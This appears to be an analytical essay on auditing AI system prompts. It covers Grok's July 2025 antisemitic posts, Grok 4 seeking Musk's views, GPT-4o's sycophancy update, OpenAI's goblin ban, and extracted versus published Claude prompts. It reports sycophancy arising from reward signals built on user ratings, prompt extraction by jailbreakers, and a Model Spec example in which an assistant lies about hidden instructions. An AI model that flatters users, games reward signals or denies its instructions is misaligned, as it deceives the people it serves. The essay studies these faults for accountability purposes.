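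Later that day, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". The public text was no longer enough to explain its behavior, and xAI eventually blamed instructions that weren't in the archive. Several prompts were changing at once, so the order of events matters.

| July 2025 | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 6 July | xAI adds the lines on biased media and politically incorrect claims | Published prompts |
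| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | A code update starts adding old instructions to the @grok bot's prompt | xAI's later statement |
| 8 July, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables @grok on X | xAI's later statement and press reports |
| 9 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from one prompt, and Grok 4 comes out | Published prompts and launch reports |
| 11 July | Grok 4 outputs a prompt that still contains that line | Extraction |
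| 12 July | xAI explains the antisemitic posts | Public statement |
| 15 July | xAI tells Grok 4 to answer from its own analysis | Published prompts |

In the full statement, copied on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI blames code "upstream" of the bot for adding a block of deprecated instructions. Its engineers ran ablations, removing or altering parts of the system to see what changed, and identified three lines as the main causes. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

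Only the first of these lines looks alarming. A reviewer could easily have approved the other two as ordinary style advice, yet xAI concluded that they made Grok echo hateful threads and put engagement ahead of its core values. Musk had explained the behavior on 9 July by saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The line about matching tone fits that description.

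On 10 July, Willison named the two instructions that xAI had added over the holiday weekend as the likely cause of the problem. They were the most suspicious lines that anyone outside xAI could see. Two days later he added a correction, because xAI had blamed different instructions, including the line missing from the archive.

Ablation is the right way to test for an effect, and it gives xAI's account more weight than a bare denial. But the statement includes no counts, test questions or example outputs, so nobody outside xAI can check the result. xAI also doesn't explain whether the published lines contributed. They were new that week, and xAI deleted one of them on 9 July, which suggests somebody there suspected that line too.

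The timing of the posts partly tests xAI's account. If the published lines were enough to cause the posts, the posts should have begun over the weekend, when xAI added those lines. If the deprecated block was necessary, the posts should fall within the 16 hours when xAI says the update was active. Most accounts focus on 8 July, which supports xAI. However, *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*, a report from the following week, describes a "multi-day series of tirades". A dated collection of the posts could show whether that description is loose or xAI's account is incomplete.

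Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, raised the more basic objection that a small edit to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, the added lines triggered Grok's behaviour, but its training had made that behaviour unusually easy to trigger. xAI's statement that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" is true of the code update, but we can learn little from it about Grok's training.

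According to xAI, the update affected only the @grok bot on X, not other services that used a Grok model. Gold reported for CNN, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab after the public bot went quiet. A system prompt extracted from the private chat would probably not have included the instructions that caused the scandal.

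xAI's word is good evidence that the deprecated block is authentic, because the company had no obvious reason to invent such damaging lines. The archive also gives some support, because the block contains the phrase "extremely skeptical", which was in the prompts that xAI published in May. One would expect this overlap if the block was an old version of the bot's prompt, although the line about offending people must then come from a version that xAI never published.

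xAI's official statement contains the line about offending people in two slightly different forms, "You tell like it is" in the full block and "You tell it like it is" among the three causes. An auditor who searched an archive for one exact sentence could miss the other, so a short, distinctive fragment is a better search term.

Willison made a separate correction on the same day as the one about xAI's culprits. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* passed on a report that the most expensive version of Grok refused to show its instructions. This looked like a retreat from openness, since Babuschkin had written in February that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. Willison then added that the cause might be an interface bug, because the website seemed to fail to display the tags in the prompt. That correction concerned only Grok 4 Heavy's apparent refusal and doesn't affect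 his finding about the missing line.

A second update to the same post raises a problem with extracting prompts from chatbots that have web access. Grok 4 Heavy eventually produced what looked like its instructions, but Willison thought it might have searched the web and found the regular Grok 4's prompt. Once a prompt is online, a chatbot can return the public copy instead of the text in its context. An auditor would then find an exact match with the official version even if the chatbot had received different instructions.

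### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

On his first attempt, Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok answered "Israel", and its visible notes recorded a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the stated reason that his stance "could provide context, given his influence".

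Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, which it readily supplied, and then separately for the instructions to its search tool. Neither text mentioned Musk, so neither supported the obvious suspicion that Grok had a hidden instruction to follow him. The closest line was an instruction to search for sources representing all parties when a controversial question required a search. It may have encouraged searching, but it gave no reason to single out Musk's opinions.

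The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) likewise found no instruction to search for Musk's views in the official prompt. Users saw Grok 4 do so when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. No extracted or published instruction explained this behaviour.

Both extractions could have missed text inserted elsewhere, but Grok's behaviour suggests that it wasn't following a fixed rule. In another user's chat, Grok responded to the same question by searching for its own past statements, and it answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches and returned a long comparison of both sides' arguments. An instruction to consult Musk on controversial subjects should have applied to both wordings. If Grok was instead looking for an opinion to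 present as its own, removing the word "you" would affect its response.

Willison guessed on 11 July that Grok had information about its developer, xAI, and xAI's owner, and reasoned from it. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because xAI could have read his post, but the company also had access to the system and chose a remedy that fits the explanation. In a comment added to the prompt on 13 July, xAI wrote that Grok's reliance on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model. The 15 July instruction to rely on independent analysis was therefore a patch for behaviour that very probably came from training.

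Before the 15 July patch, the model searched for Musk's opinions even though the extracted prompt didn't mention him. The patch added a line telling the model not to defer to him. Anyone who scanned the prompts for the owner's name would therefore have flagged only the version with the fix.

xAI patched a related fault at the same time. Grok 4 Heavy had been answering questions about its surname with "Hitler". According to xAI, the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found coverage of the MechaHitler episode. A new line told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later appended the words "even when asked", Willison noted, which suggests that the first version of the line hadn't fully worked.

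### Rerunning the published prompts

Outsiders can also use an archive of old prompts to test how the prompts affect a chatbot's answers. The New York Times used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, under the different prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the results.

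When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the prompt of 16 May, but under the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

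This is better evidence of the prompt's effect than any of the three incidents provides. The Times varied the prompt while asking the same questions, whereas users comparing Grok's answers from one week to the next couldn't know what else had changed. The Times also put the questions to a version for businesses that runs without the consumer prompts, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

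The reconstruction could include only text that xAI had published, so it would have missed anything like July's deprecated block. The "unprompted" business version may also have received text from xAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's sheet, by November 2025 the archive included prefixes that xAI injects into API requests to Grok models. If a prefix was in force during the tests, the business version was running under a different xAI prompt, and the tests compared two sets of instructions.

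An instruction to consider politically incorrect claims is compatible with xAI's stated aim of seeking the truth, especially as it required such claims to be well substantiated. The instruction is harder to reconcile with the "political neutrality" that xAI also claims, because the consumer prompts made Grok's answers less neutral than those it gave without them. In June, Musk had publicly complained about Grok's answer on political violence and promised to fix it, so this change, unlike those of February and May, can't be blamed on an employee acting alone.

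### What a published template leaves out

SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* explains that the files on GitHub are Jinja templates. They differ from the finished text that Grok receives because they contain variables, which are named gaps that software fills in for each request, alongside fixed sentences. Some gaps are unavoidable because a public file can't contain every user's details. For example, a Grok prompt that Willison described in December 2024 began with the user's name, X handle and location.

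A variable can hold a whole instruction as easily as a name. Take Alder, the invented developer that promised not to favour any party, and suppose that it publishes this template, with the variables in capitals:

- *You are Alder's assistant. Today is DATE. EXTRA_GUIDANCE Treat every party fairly.*

On Monday, EXTRA_GUIDANCE is empty, and the model gets three harmless sentences. On Tuesday, an employee sets the variable to "Present the Harbour Party's tax plan as the responsible one." The template hasn't changed, so Alder's archive is accurate and up to date on both days, but it doesn't include Tuesday's instruction. Alder may have had a good reason to create the variable, such as adding a notice during an outage.

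Templates can also contain conditions that include a passage only for certain users or models, and readers may be unable to tell from the template who gets it. Programmers can leave comments in a template that the software removes before the prompt reaches the model, so a published file may contain sentences that the chatbot never receives. xAI's remark about a "truth-seeking AI" may have been such a comment.

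Finally, other software can add text after the template has been filled in. In its July statement, xAI described instructions that an upstream change "appended", but didn't specify whether they arrived through a variable or by some other route. Either way, the archive could lack them without xAI having falsified a file. Willison recommended that xAI update the archive automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, since its manual process was clearly inadequate. That would have kept the templates current but wouldn't have captured the deprecated block unless xAI also published the assembled text.

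Extraction has an advantage here because it tries to recover the assembled prompt, with the template's variables filled in. An auditor who compares an extracted prompt with the public template should set aside expected differences, such as the date, before asking the developer about the rest. The filled-in variables can also help an auditor tell a real prompt from a copy the model found on GitHub, the problem Willison noticed in Grok 4 Heavy. A copy would have empty variables or someone else's details in place of the auditor's own. This safeguard is only partial, because a model might fill in the variables itself.

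Some prompts were missing from the archive. In August 2025 Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its personas, including a romantic anime character called Ani, a therapist, a doctor and a "crazy conspiracist". The conspiracist was told to have wild theories about everything and to keep the user engaged with follow-up questions, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's list of the archive's contents included the main chatbots, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and the API prefixes, but no personas.

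We can be unusually confident that these prompts are authentic, because they came from xAI's website and not from a model's account of itself. They applied only to people who chose the persona. Whether they conflict with xAI's stated aims is debatable. A user who selects a conspiracist presumably expects fiction, and role-play doesn't have to be true. But 404 Media describes the instruction as one to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world, which goes further than playing a part. The exposed text alone doesn't show whether anyone was persuaded.

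### The archive after November 2025

By September 2026, the archive had not been updated for ten months, and there was little reason to believe it matched the prompts Grok was using. xAI, which calls itself SpaceXAI on GitHub, was still active there and had updated three other repositories on 10 September. It would be remarkable, though possible, if Grok's prompts had not changed in those ten months, given the frequent revisions of July 2025 and the newer versions of Grok that had appeared in the meantime. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of extracted prompts, lists text for Grok 4.2, a version missing from the Future of Life Institute's November inventory.

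xAI had committed to keeping the archive regularly updated, and on that point it appears to have broken a published promise. The conclusion doesn't depend on what the newer prompts contain, only on their having changed.

An outdated archive can mislead people who use it in good faith. In January 2026, when Grok faced criticism for producing sexualised images, *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined its safety instructions on GitHub. The instructions prohibited any help with sexual exploitation of children, but they also told Grok to "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions when a request was ambiguous. The file was two months old by then. It was a reasonable lead for a reporter, but an auditor would have needed evidence that the text still applied to image requests before blaming it for the images.

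When JustAsk extracted the prompt of Grok 4.1 Fast in January 2026, xAI's public file served as the known original, but for Grok 4.2 there is extracted text and no official file from the same period. An auditor could still compare the extracted text with the November 2025 public file. Long shared passages would suggest that the extraction had picked up real xAI text, though perhaps from the public copy. A new sentence could be a recent addition or something the model made up.

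xAI has meanwhile disclosed much more about a different product. In July 2026 it released the entire code of Grok Build, its coding agent, after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to xAI's servers. The release includes the agent's main system prompt and the one for its subagents, which are helper agents that take on parts of a task. Oddly, as Willison noticed, only the subagents' prompt forbids revealing its contents. Because the code that assembles the prompts is public too, an outsider can see how the program fills in a template before sending it, which the chatbot's archive has never allowed. The code arrived as a single upload with no earlier history, so it can't show what the agent's instructions were before that month.

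## GPT-4o in April 2025: a prompt change and a fault that came from training

xAI blamed Grok's worst episodes of 2025 on its instructions, but a suspicious line in a prompt can also lead readers to the wrong cause. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. An OpenAI employee blamed the system prompt, and users extracted a line that seemed to explain the problem. OpenAI later attributed the fault to training.

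### From the update to the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

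Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the prompt change as a "first fix". He wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. Willison asked whether anyone had saved the prompt from before and after the fix, and a user called Pliny, known for getting chatbots to ignore their restrictions, had extracted both. Willison (2025) posted the differences on 29 April in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt contained the phrases "you adapt to the user's tone and preference" and "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one contained instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

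OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. In it, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback from users and didn't mention that it had already edited the prompt. The fuller account, with the dates above, followed on 2 May.

Some of the flattery predated the update. *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, a news report, describes weeks of complaints that ChatGPT constantly agreed with people, and mentions users who believed they had "awakened" the chatbot, in some cases before the update came out. The update made an existing problem much worse, which makes it harder to identify a single cause.

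### The prompt and the rule against sycophancy

The edition of OpenAI's published rules in force at the time, the *Model Spec* (2025), says that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". It also says that the assistant should not change its position just to agree with someone, and that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question.

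ChatGPT's answers clearly broke this rule, and OpenAI's account says the spec "explicitly discourages" such behaviour. It is much less clear that the old prompt broke it, because matching a user's tone is a matter of style and the rule is mainly about substance. In one of the spec's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. The approved answer is warm and full of compliments, but it mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern. The answer the spec marks as a violation is just as friendly but leaves this out. A chatbot could match the user's tone and still give the approved answer.

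The most awkward word in the old prompt is "preference". It could refer to a preference for short answers or bullet points, but a model might also apply it to the user's opinions, and the spec forbids adapting to those. The new prompt nearly restates the spec's rule. An auditor who had only the new prompt would find no conflict with the spec, even though OpenAI wrote that prompt because ChatGPT was breaking the rule.

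### What OpenAI says went wrong

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the added signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

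A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings could have a large effect, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

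OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It published no experiment that separates their effects. The two accounts differ slightly about the ratings. On 29 April OpenAI described them as part of how it normally teaches its models, while on 2 May it said the update had introduced them as an additional reward. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time they had served as an additional reward, and considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

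Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, stressed that OpenAI had released new weights as well as a new prompt. He suspected that the company had trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o had learned to score well on those predictions to the detriment of other goals. This fits OpenAI's account, though that account gives less detail about the method.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI admitted that none of the evaluations it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec had a rule against it. For an audit of whether OpenAI follows its published rules, this admission matters more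 than anything in either prompt.

### Why the prompt pointed to the wrong cause

OpenAI confirmed that the system prompt's line about matching the user's "vibe" did not cause ChatGPT's flattery, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The two extracted prompts had seemed to show otherwise, because the flattery subsided after OpenAI removed the line. McLaughlin's post supported that reading, and Willison at first introduced the old text as the prompt "that caused the sycophancy", though he later added a correction. MacStories likewise wrote that the prompt change "may have caused this".

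Pliny's texts came from before and after the fix. To find the cause, an auditor would also need the prompt from before the update.

| Period in 2025 | Model | System prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier GPT-4o | Reportedly had the "vibe" line | Some complaints of flattery |
| 25 to 27 April | Updated GPT-4o | Had the "vibe" line | Much more sycophantic |
| From late on 27 April | Updated GPT-4o, with the earlier version returning from 28 April | Told the model to avoid flattery | More balanced by the end of the rollback |

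If the observers are right, the line stayed the same while the model changed, so the line alone can't explain why the flattery got worse on 25 April. It could still have contributed to the earlier complaints, or made the updated model more sycophantic than a different prompt would have. OpenAI's denial doesn't settle either possibility.

It is also unclear how much the edit helped, because the rollback began within a day. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, claimed that the extracted text showed "exactly what OpenAI modified to trigger this return to normal". This claim went beyond the evidence, because restoring the old weights would also have reduced the flattery.

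A proper test would run both versions of the model under both prompts. The earlier version might, for example, flatter users in 10% of answers under either prompt, while the updated version did so in 50% under the old prompt and 25% under the new one. Those results would show that the edit substantially reduced a fault that came from the new weights. Testing a third prompt with neither line would show whether the improvement came from removing the old instruction or adding the new one. OpenAI could run this experiment, but outsiders could no longer do so in ChatGPT once the company withdrew the update.

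### What the extracted text did establish

The texts are very probably authentic, although they came from a single user and OpenAI had published no official version. McLaughlin had confirmed that the prompt had changed, the new wording addressed the fault OpenAI was trying to fix, and OpenAI later treated the "vibe" line as real when commenting on it. OpenAI quoted neither prompt in its two accounts, so without the extraction the public would not have known what the company changed.

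The prompt texts alone show that OpenAI made the edit by 29 April, and OpenAI's second account dates it to late on 27 April. The purpose of the edit is also plain from the texts, because the new prompt includes an instruction to avoid sycophantic flattery. The texts don't show whether every user received the same wording or how long the new version lasted, though Willison described it as a temporary workaround.

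If ChatGPT had denied that the extracted text was real, that would not have been evidence that the text was false, because the Model Spec permits the assistant to lie to protect confidential instructions. In one of the spec's examples, hidden instructions ban the word "delve". A user quotes part of the ban and demands a yes-or-no answer on whether the assistant has seen that text recently. The approved answer is "no", which the spec openly calls a lie.

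### The goblin rule

An official OpenAI prompt raised a similar question about cause in April 2026, when the company posted the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, on GitHub. Willison (2026) quoted one of them: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they were unambiguously relevant to the user's query. The prohibition appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

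Nobody had to extract this text, so its authenticity wasn't in doubt, but it didn't explain why OpenAI had written it. *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins* called the reason unclear. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* rightly suggested that the rule was correcting a habit the model had already shown.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to training. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When the problem got worse with GPT-5.4, the company found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

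In its prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI asked for "playful use of language", but the passages it quotes don't mention goblins or any other creature. The stronger influence was a reward signal used to train the model to sound nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused some of the model's answers as training examples. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 but had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Employees noticed the mentions of goblins while testing that model in Codex, and OpenAI added the prohibition to suppress them.

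OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines removed. Outsiders could therefore give the same model the same tasks with and without the rule and count how often it mentions creatures. OpenAI's account includes no such count, so it shows why the company added the rule but not how well the rule worked.

### Prohibitions as evidence of past faults

The prohibition on goblins is evidence that the model had been talking about them too much. Lambert quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell, who explains that prompt writers start with tests and then look for a prompt that passes them. If so, many instructions are there because the model did badly without them. The line telling Grok 4 not to defer to Musk's views was added to fix a problem of this kind.

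Other examples come from Kevin Schaul's Washington Post article *See the hidden rules behind AI*, which RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) discusses. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek report on the article, lists several instructions that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had extracted. One barred ChatGPT from using certain stock phrases, including one that translates as "The short answer is". OpenAI would have little reason to ban such an ordinary phrase unless the model overused it.

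Another instruction told Claude never to reproduce song lyrics, not even a verse. This is weaker evidence of a past fault, because copyright law gives Anthropic a reason to write the rule even if Claude had never quoted a song. A prohibition is stronger evidence when the developer would have been unlikely to write it as a precaution, as with a ban on mentioning raccoons.

The same reasoning applies to Alder, the invented developer that promised political neutrality. If its extracted prompt included "Treat all parties fairly", an auditor would learn little about how the assistant had behaved, since any cautious company might write that. "Do not favour the Harbour Party" would be more informative. It is consistent with Alder's promise, but naming one party suggests that somebody had noticed the assistant favouring it, or had at least complained. An auditor should find out when the line first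 appeared, search for complaints from before then, and test the model without the line.

Lambert would rather have a model spec than the details of a system prompt, because outsiders can learn from a spec what the developer is aiming for. But the Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy throughout the GPT-4o incident, and outsiders could not tell from it that ChatGPT was breaking that rule. The extracted edit to the system prompt showed which rule OpenAI was struggling to enforce that week.

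A fix in a system prompt also works only where that prompt is used. The fault is in the model's weights, so another company that builds on the same model with its own prompt could still encounter it.

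## Claude: extracted text compared with what Anthropic has published

Anthropic publishes prompts for Claude, so an auditor can check extracted text against them, but they cover only part of the text that Claude receives. OpenAI published neither of the ChatGPT prompts that Pliny extracted in April 2025, so outsiders couldn't check those line by line.

### What Anthropic publishes

On 26 August 2024 Alex Albert of Anthropic announced that the company would log changes to the default prompts of claude.ai and the Claude mobile apps, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The archive goes back to July 2024 (Willison 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). Some models have several dated entries, because Anthropic sometimes edits a prompt without releasing a new model.

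Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, a desktop tool for people who don't program, as Willison (2026) points out in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The archive's current index page also warns that some chats use unpublished versions of the prompt. An apparently older copy of the page lacks this warning, so its readers could reasonably have assumed that every chat used the published text.

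*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes asking Claude Opus 4 what model it was through the API, which doesn't use the published prompts. Claude gave its name and maker and called itself helpful, harmless and honest, but it didn't give its version, which the app's prompt supplies. The answer closely resembles the vague self-descriptions that made up most of JustAsk's results. This adds to the suspicion that many of the models JustAsk tested had no prompt to extract.

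An auditor shouldn't reject an extracted line merely because it differs from another official document. The Claude 4 prompt, for example, gave the end of January 2025 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge, while Anthropic's table of models gave March 2025 as the end of its training data. Both dates may be right, since they describe slightly different things. But if Anthropic had kept the prompt secret, anyone who extracted the January date might have dismissed it as the model's mistake.

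### Claude 4: a familiar opening and a long unpublished remainder

In May 2025, within days of Claude 4's release, Pliny posted what appeared to be its full prompt. Willison reported that the extracted text began with the same material as the official prompt, although he didn't publish a line-by-line comparison. The rest contained a great deal that Anthropic hadn't published, including 6,471 tokens of instructions about web search, guidance on artifacts (small applications that Claude builds inside a chat), and an explanation of the writing styles that users can choose.

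The matching opening makes the rest only somewhat more credible. Anthropic had already published the official prompt when Willison wrote, so a forger could have copied it and added other instructions. A model could also have reproduced its real prompt and then added invented text in the same style.

Trivial details can be a better test of whether extracted text is real. When Willison compared the official prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, he found that they differed only in their information about the model and in a full stop after the date, which only the Opus prompt had. A model that was guessing would be unlikely to reproduce that difference, so extractions that showed it before Anthropic published the prompts would be good evidence that the model was copying real text.

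This kind of check requires the model's raw output, but collectors often tidy what they post. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) reports that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, the hobbyist from Iceland, said he had uploaded many files in a form meant to be easier to read, and that one file was closest to the original. That file is the best one for an audit, because a missing full stop in any of the others could be Johnson's own edit.

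Even genuine instructions can be wrong about the product. The extracted prompt listed the software libraries that artifacts could use, with a note that no others were available, but Willison knew that Pyodide also worked. Anthropic probably hadn't kept the list up to date, but an auditor who tested it against the product might have concluded that the model had invented it.

### Copyright rules missing from the official page

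Most of the unpublished Claude 4 text has little to do with Anthropic's published rules. Programmers care which libraries an artifact can use, but Anthropic has made no promise about that. The copyright instructions are more significant. They limited Claude to one short quotation per answer, banned song lyrics, and told it never to "apologize or admit to any copyright infringement even if accused by the user".

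This is somewhat at odds with official text from eight months later. The January 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page that reproduces the prompts in English, tells Claude to own its mistakes "honestly" and work to fix them. A chatbot that copies a whole chorus against its instructions and then refuses to apologize isn't owning its mistake.

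Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The stated reason for the instruction is that Claude isn't a lawyer, and whether copying a passage infringes copyright is a legal question. Claude could follow both texts by admitting that it had copied the chorus while declining to say whether this was infringement. It is also unclear whether the copyright line was still in force in January 2026. The extracted line therefore doesn't establish a conflict by itself, but an auditor could test for one by confronting Claude with a passage it has copied.

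The ban on lyrics shows how an accurate official archive can still mislead readers about when a rule began. In September 2026, Anthropic added a long section to the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books. The extracted Claude 4 prompt had already banned lyrics 15 months earlier, in its search instructions. Two music publishers had sued Anthropic a few days before the new section was added, according to press reports, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. Someone who read only the archive would conclude that the lawsuit had led Anthropic to ban lyrics.

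Unlike the older rule, the newer one covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and exempts songs and poems first published before 1929. The lawsuit may well explain why Anthropic expanded the rule or moved it into the core prompt, but Anthropic had evidently thought of the rule long before the suit was filed.

### Opus 4.7: two texts from the same week

Official and extracted text can be compared most closely for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026. Two days later, Willison published his comparison of the official prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An anonymous web page, *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* (2026), presents an extracted Opus 4.7 prompt dated 17 April. The table shows some of the passages Willison reports beside the extracted versions.

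| Subject | Official prompt, as Willison reports it | Extracted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A user who wants to stop | Claude must not try to prolong the chat | Same words |
| Signs of disordered eating | Claude must not give specific numbers or plans | Same words |
| Length of answers | "focused and concise" | "focused, brief, and concise" |
| Missing capabilities | Claude must search for a suitable tool before saying it has none | Same rule in different words |
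| Acting or asking first | A new section on the subject | No section under that name |
| Claude in PowerPoint | On the list of products | Not on the list |
| Actions written between asterisks | Anthropic has deleted the line against them | The line is still there |
| Web search | Not among the changes he highlights | Claude must search before every factual question about the present |

The long identical sentences show that the extracted text contains real Anthropic wording. The differences suggest that whoever made the page didn't simply copy the official one. These differences could be extraction errors, but a better explanation is that Anthropic uses more than one version of the prompt. The extracted prompt describes Claude as having a web search tool, and Anthropic now acknowledges that chats with search turned on use versions it doesn't publish.

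Later official text supports this explanation. The November 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the phrase "focused, brief, and concise". It also contains a two-sentence paragraph about helping by default that appears word for word in the extracted April prompt. If the date on the anonymous page is right, its author had this wording about seven months before the November prompt. The extra word "brief" therefore seems to be Anthropic's wording rather than an error by the model.

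This doesn't authenticate every line. The anonymous page shortens passages it describes as unchanged, so errors in them could go unnoticed. It also compares Opus 4.7 with an earlier prompt for Sonnet 4.6, whereas Willison compares it with Opus 4.6. A passage can therefore count as "new" in one comparison and not in the other even if both are accurate, so an auditor should compare the full texts rather than two people's lists of changes. The different baselines can't explain why the PowerPoint tool is present in one Opus 4.7 prompt and absent from the other.

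An extracted prompt can also differ from a published one because the two date from different times. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has an entry dated 9 November 2026 that mentions models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't exist in April. Anyone who compared the April extraction with that entry would find many differences that weren't caused by extraction.

Variants can also make correct behaviour look like a violation. Suppose a user asks how many messages she can send. In the official prompts for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to say that it doesn't know and to point her to the support site. In the extracted Opus 4.7 prompt, Claude is told to search Anthropic's documentation and answer from it. A tester with search turned on might compare Claude's answer with the published text and report that Claude was ignoring its instructions, when it was following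 the instructions for that kind of chat.

A separate problem is that the list of tools Willison got from Opus 4.7 may be incomplete. Claude named 23 tools, including ones for searching past conversations and fetching sports results. But the extracted prompt describes the visible list as "partial by design", because Claude has to search for some tools before it can use them. The official prompt likewise mentions tools that are "available but deferred". Claude could therefore have copied every tool description in its context exactly and still left out tools it could use.

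### The rules for ending a conversation

Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5 told Claude to give an abusive user a single warning before using a tool that ends the conversation. The prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the chatbot described detailed rules. Under these rules, it would try several times to redirect a persistently abusive user, then give a clear warning, and only then end the chat. If a user asked it to end the chat, it would first check that the user understood this was permanent.

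According to Claude, these rules came from one of several blocks of text that are added after the core prompt, depending on which features are active. Other blocks covered memory, web search and file creation. This is only a model's account of its own context, from one conversation, but it is specific and consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only the core prompt.

An outsider can easily test part of the extracted text by asking Claude to end a chat. A model can make up a rule about a tool, but it can't close the conversation unless the tool exists. This test would confirm that the tool exists and perhaps that Claude asks the user for confirmation. To learn how many times Claude tries to redirect an abusive user, an auditor would have to send it abusive messages.

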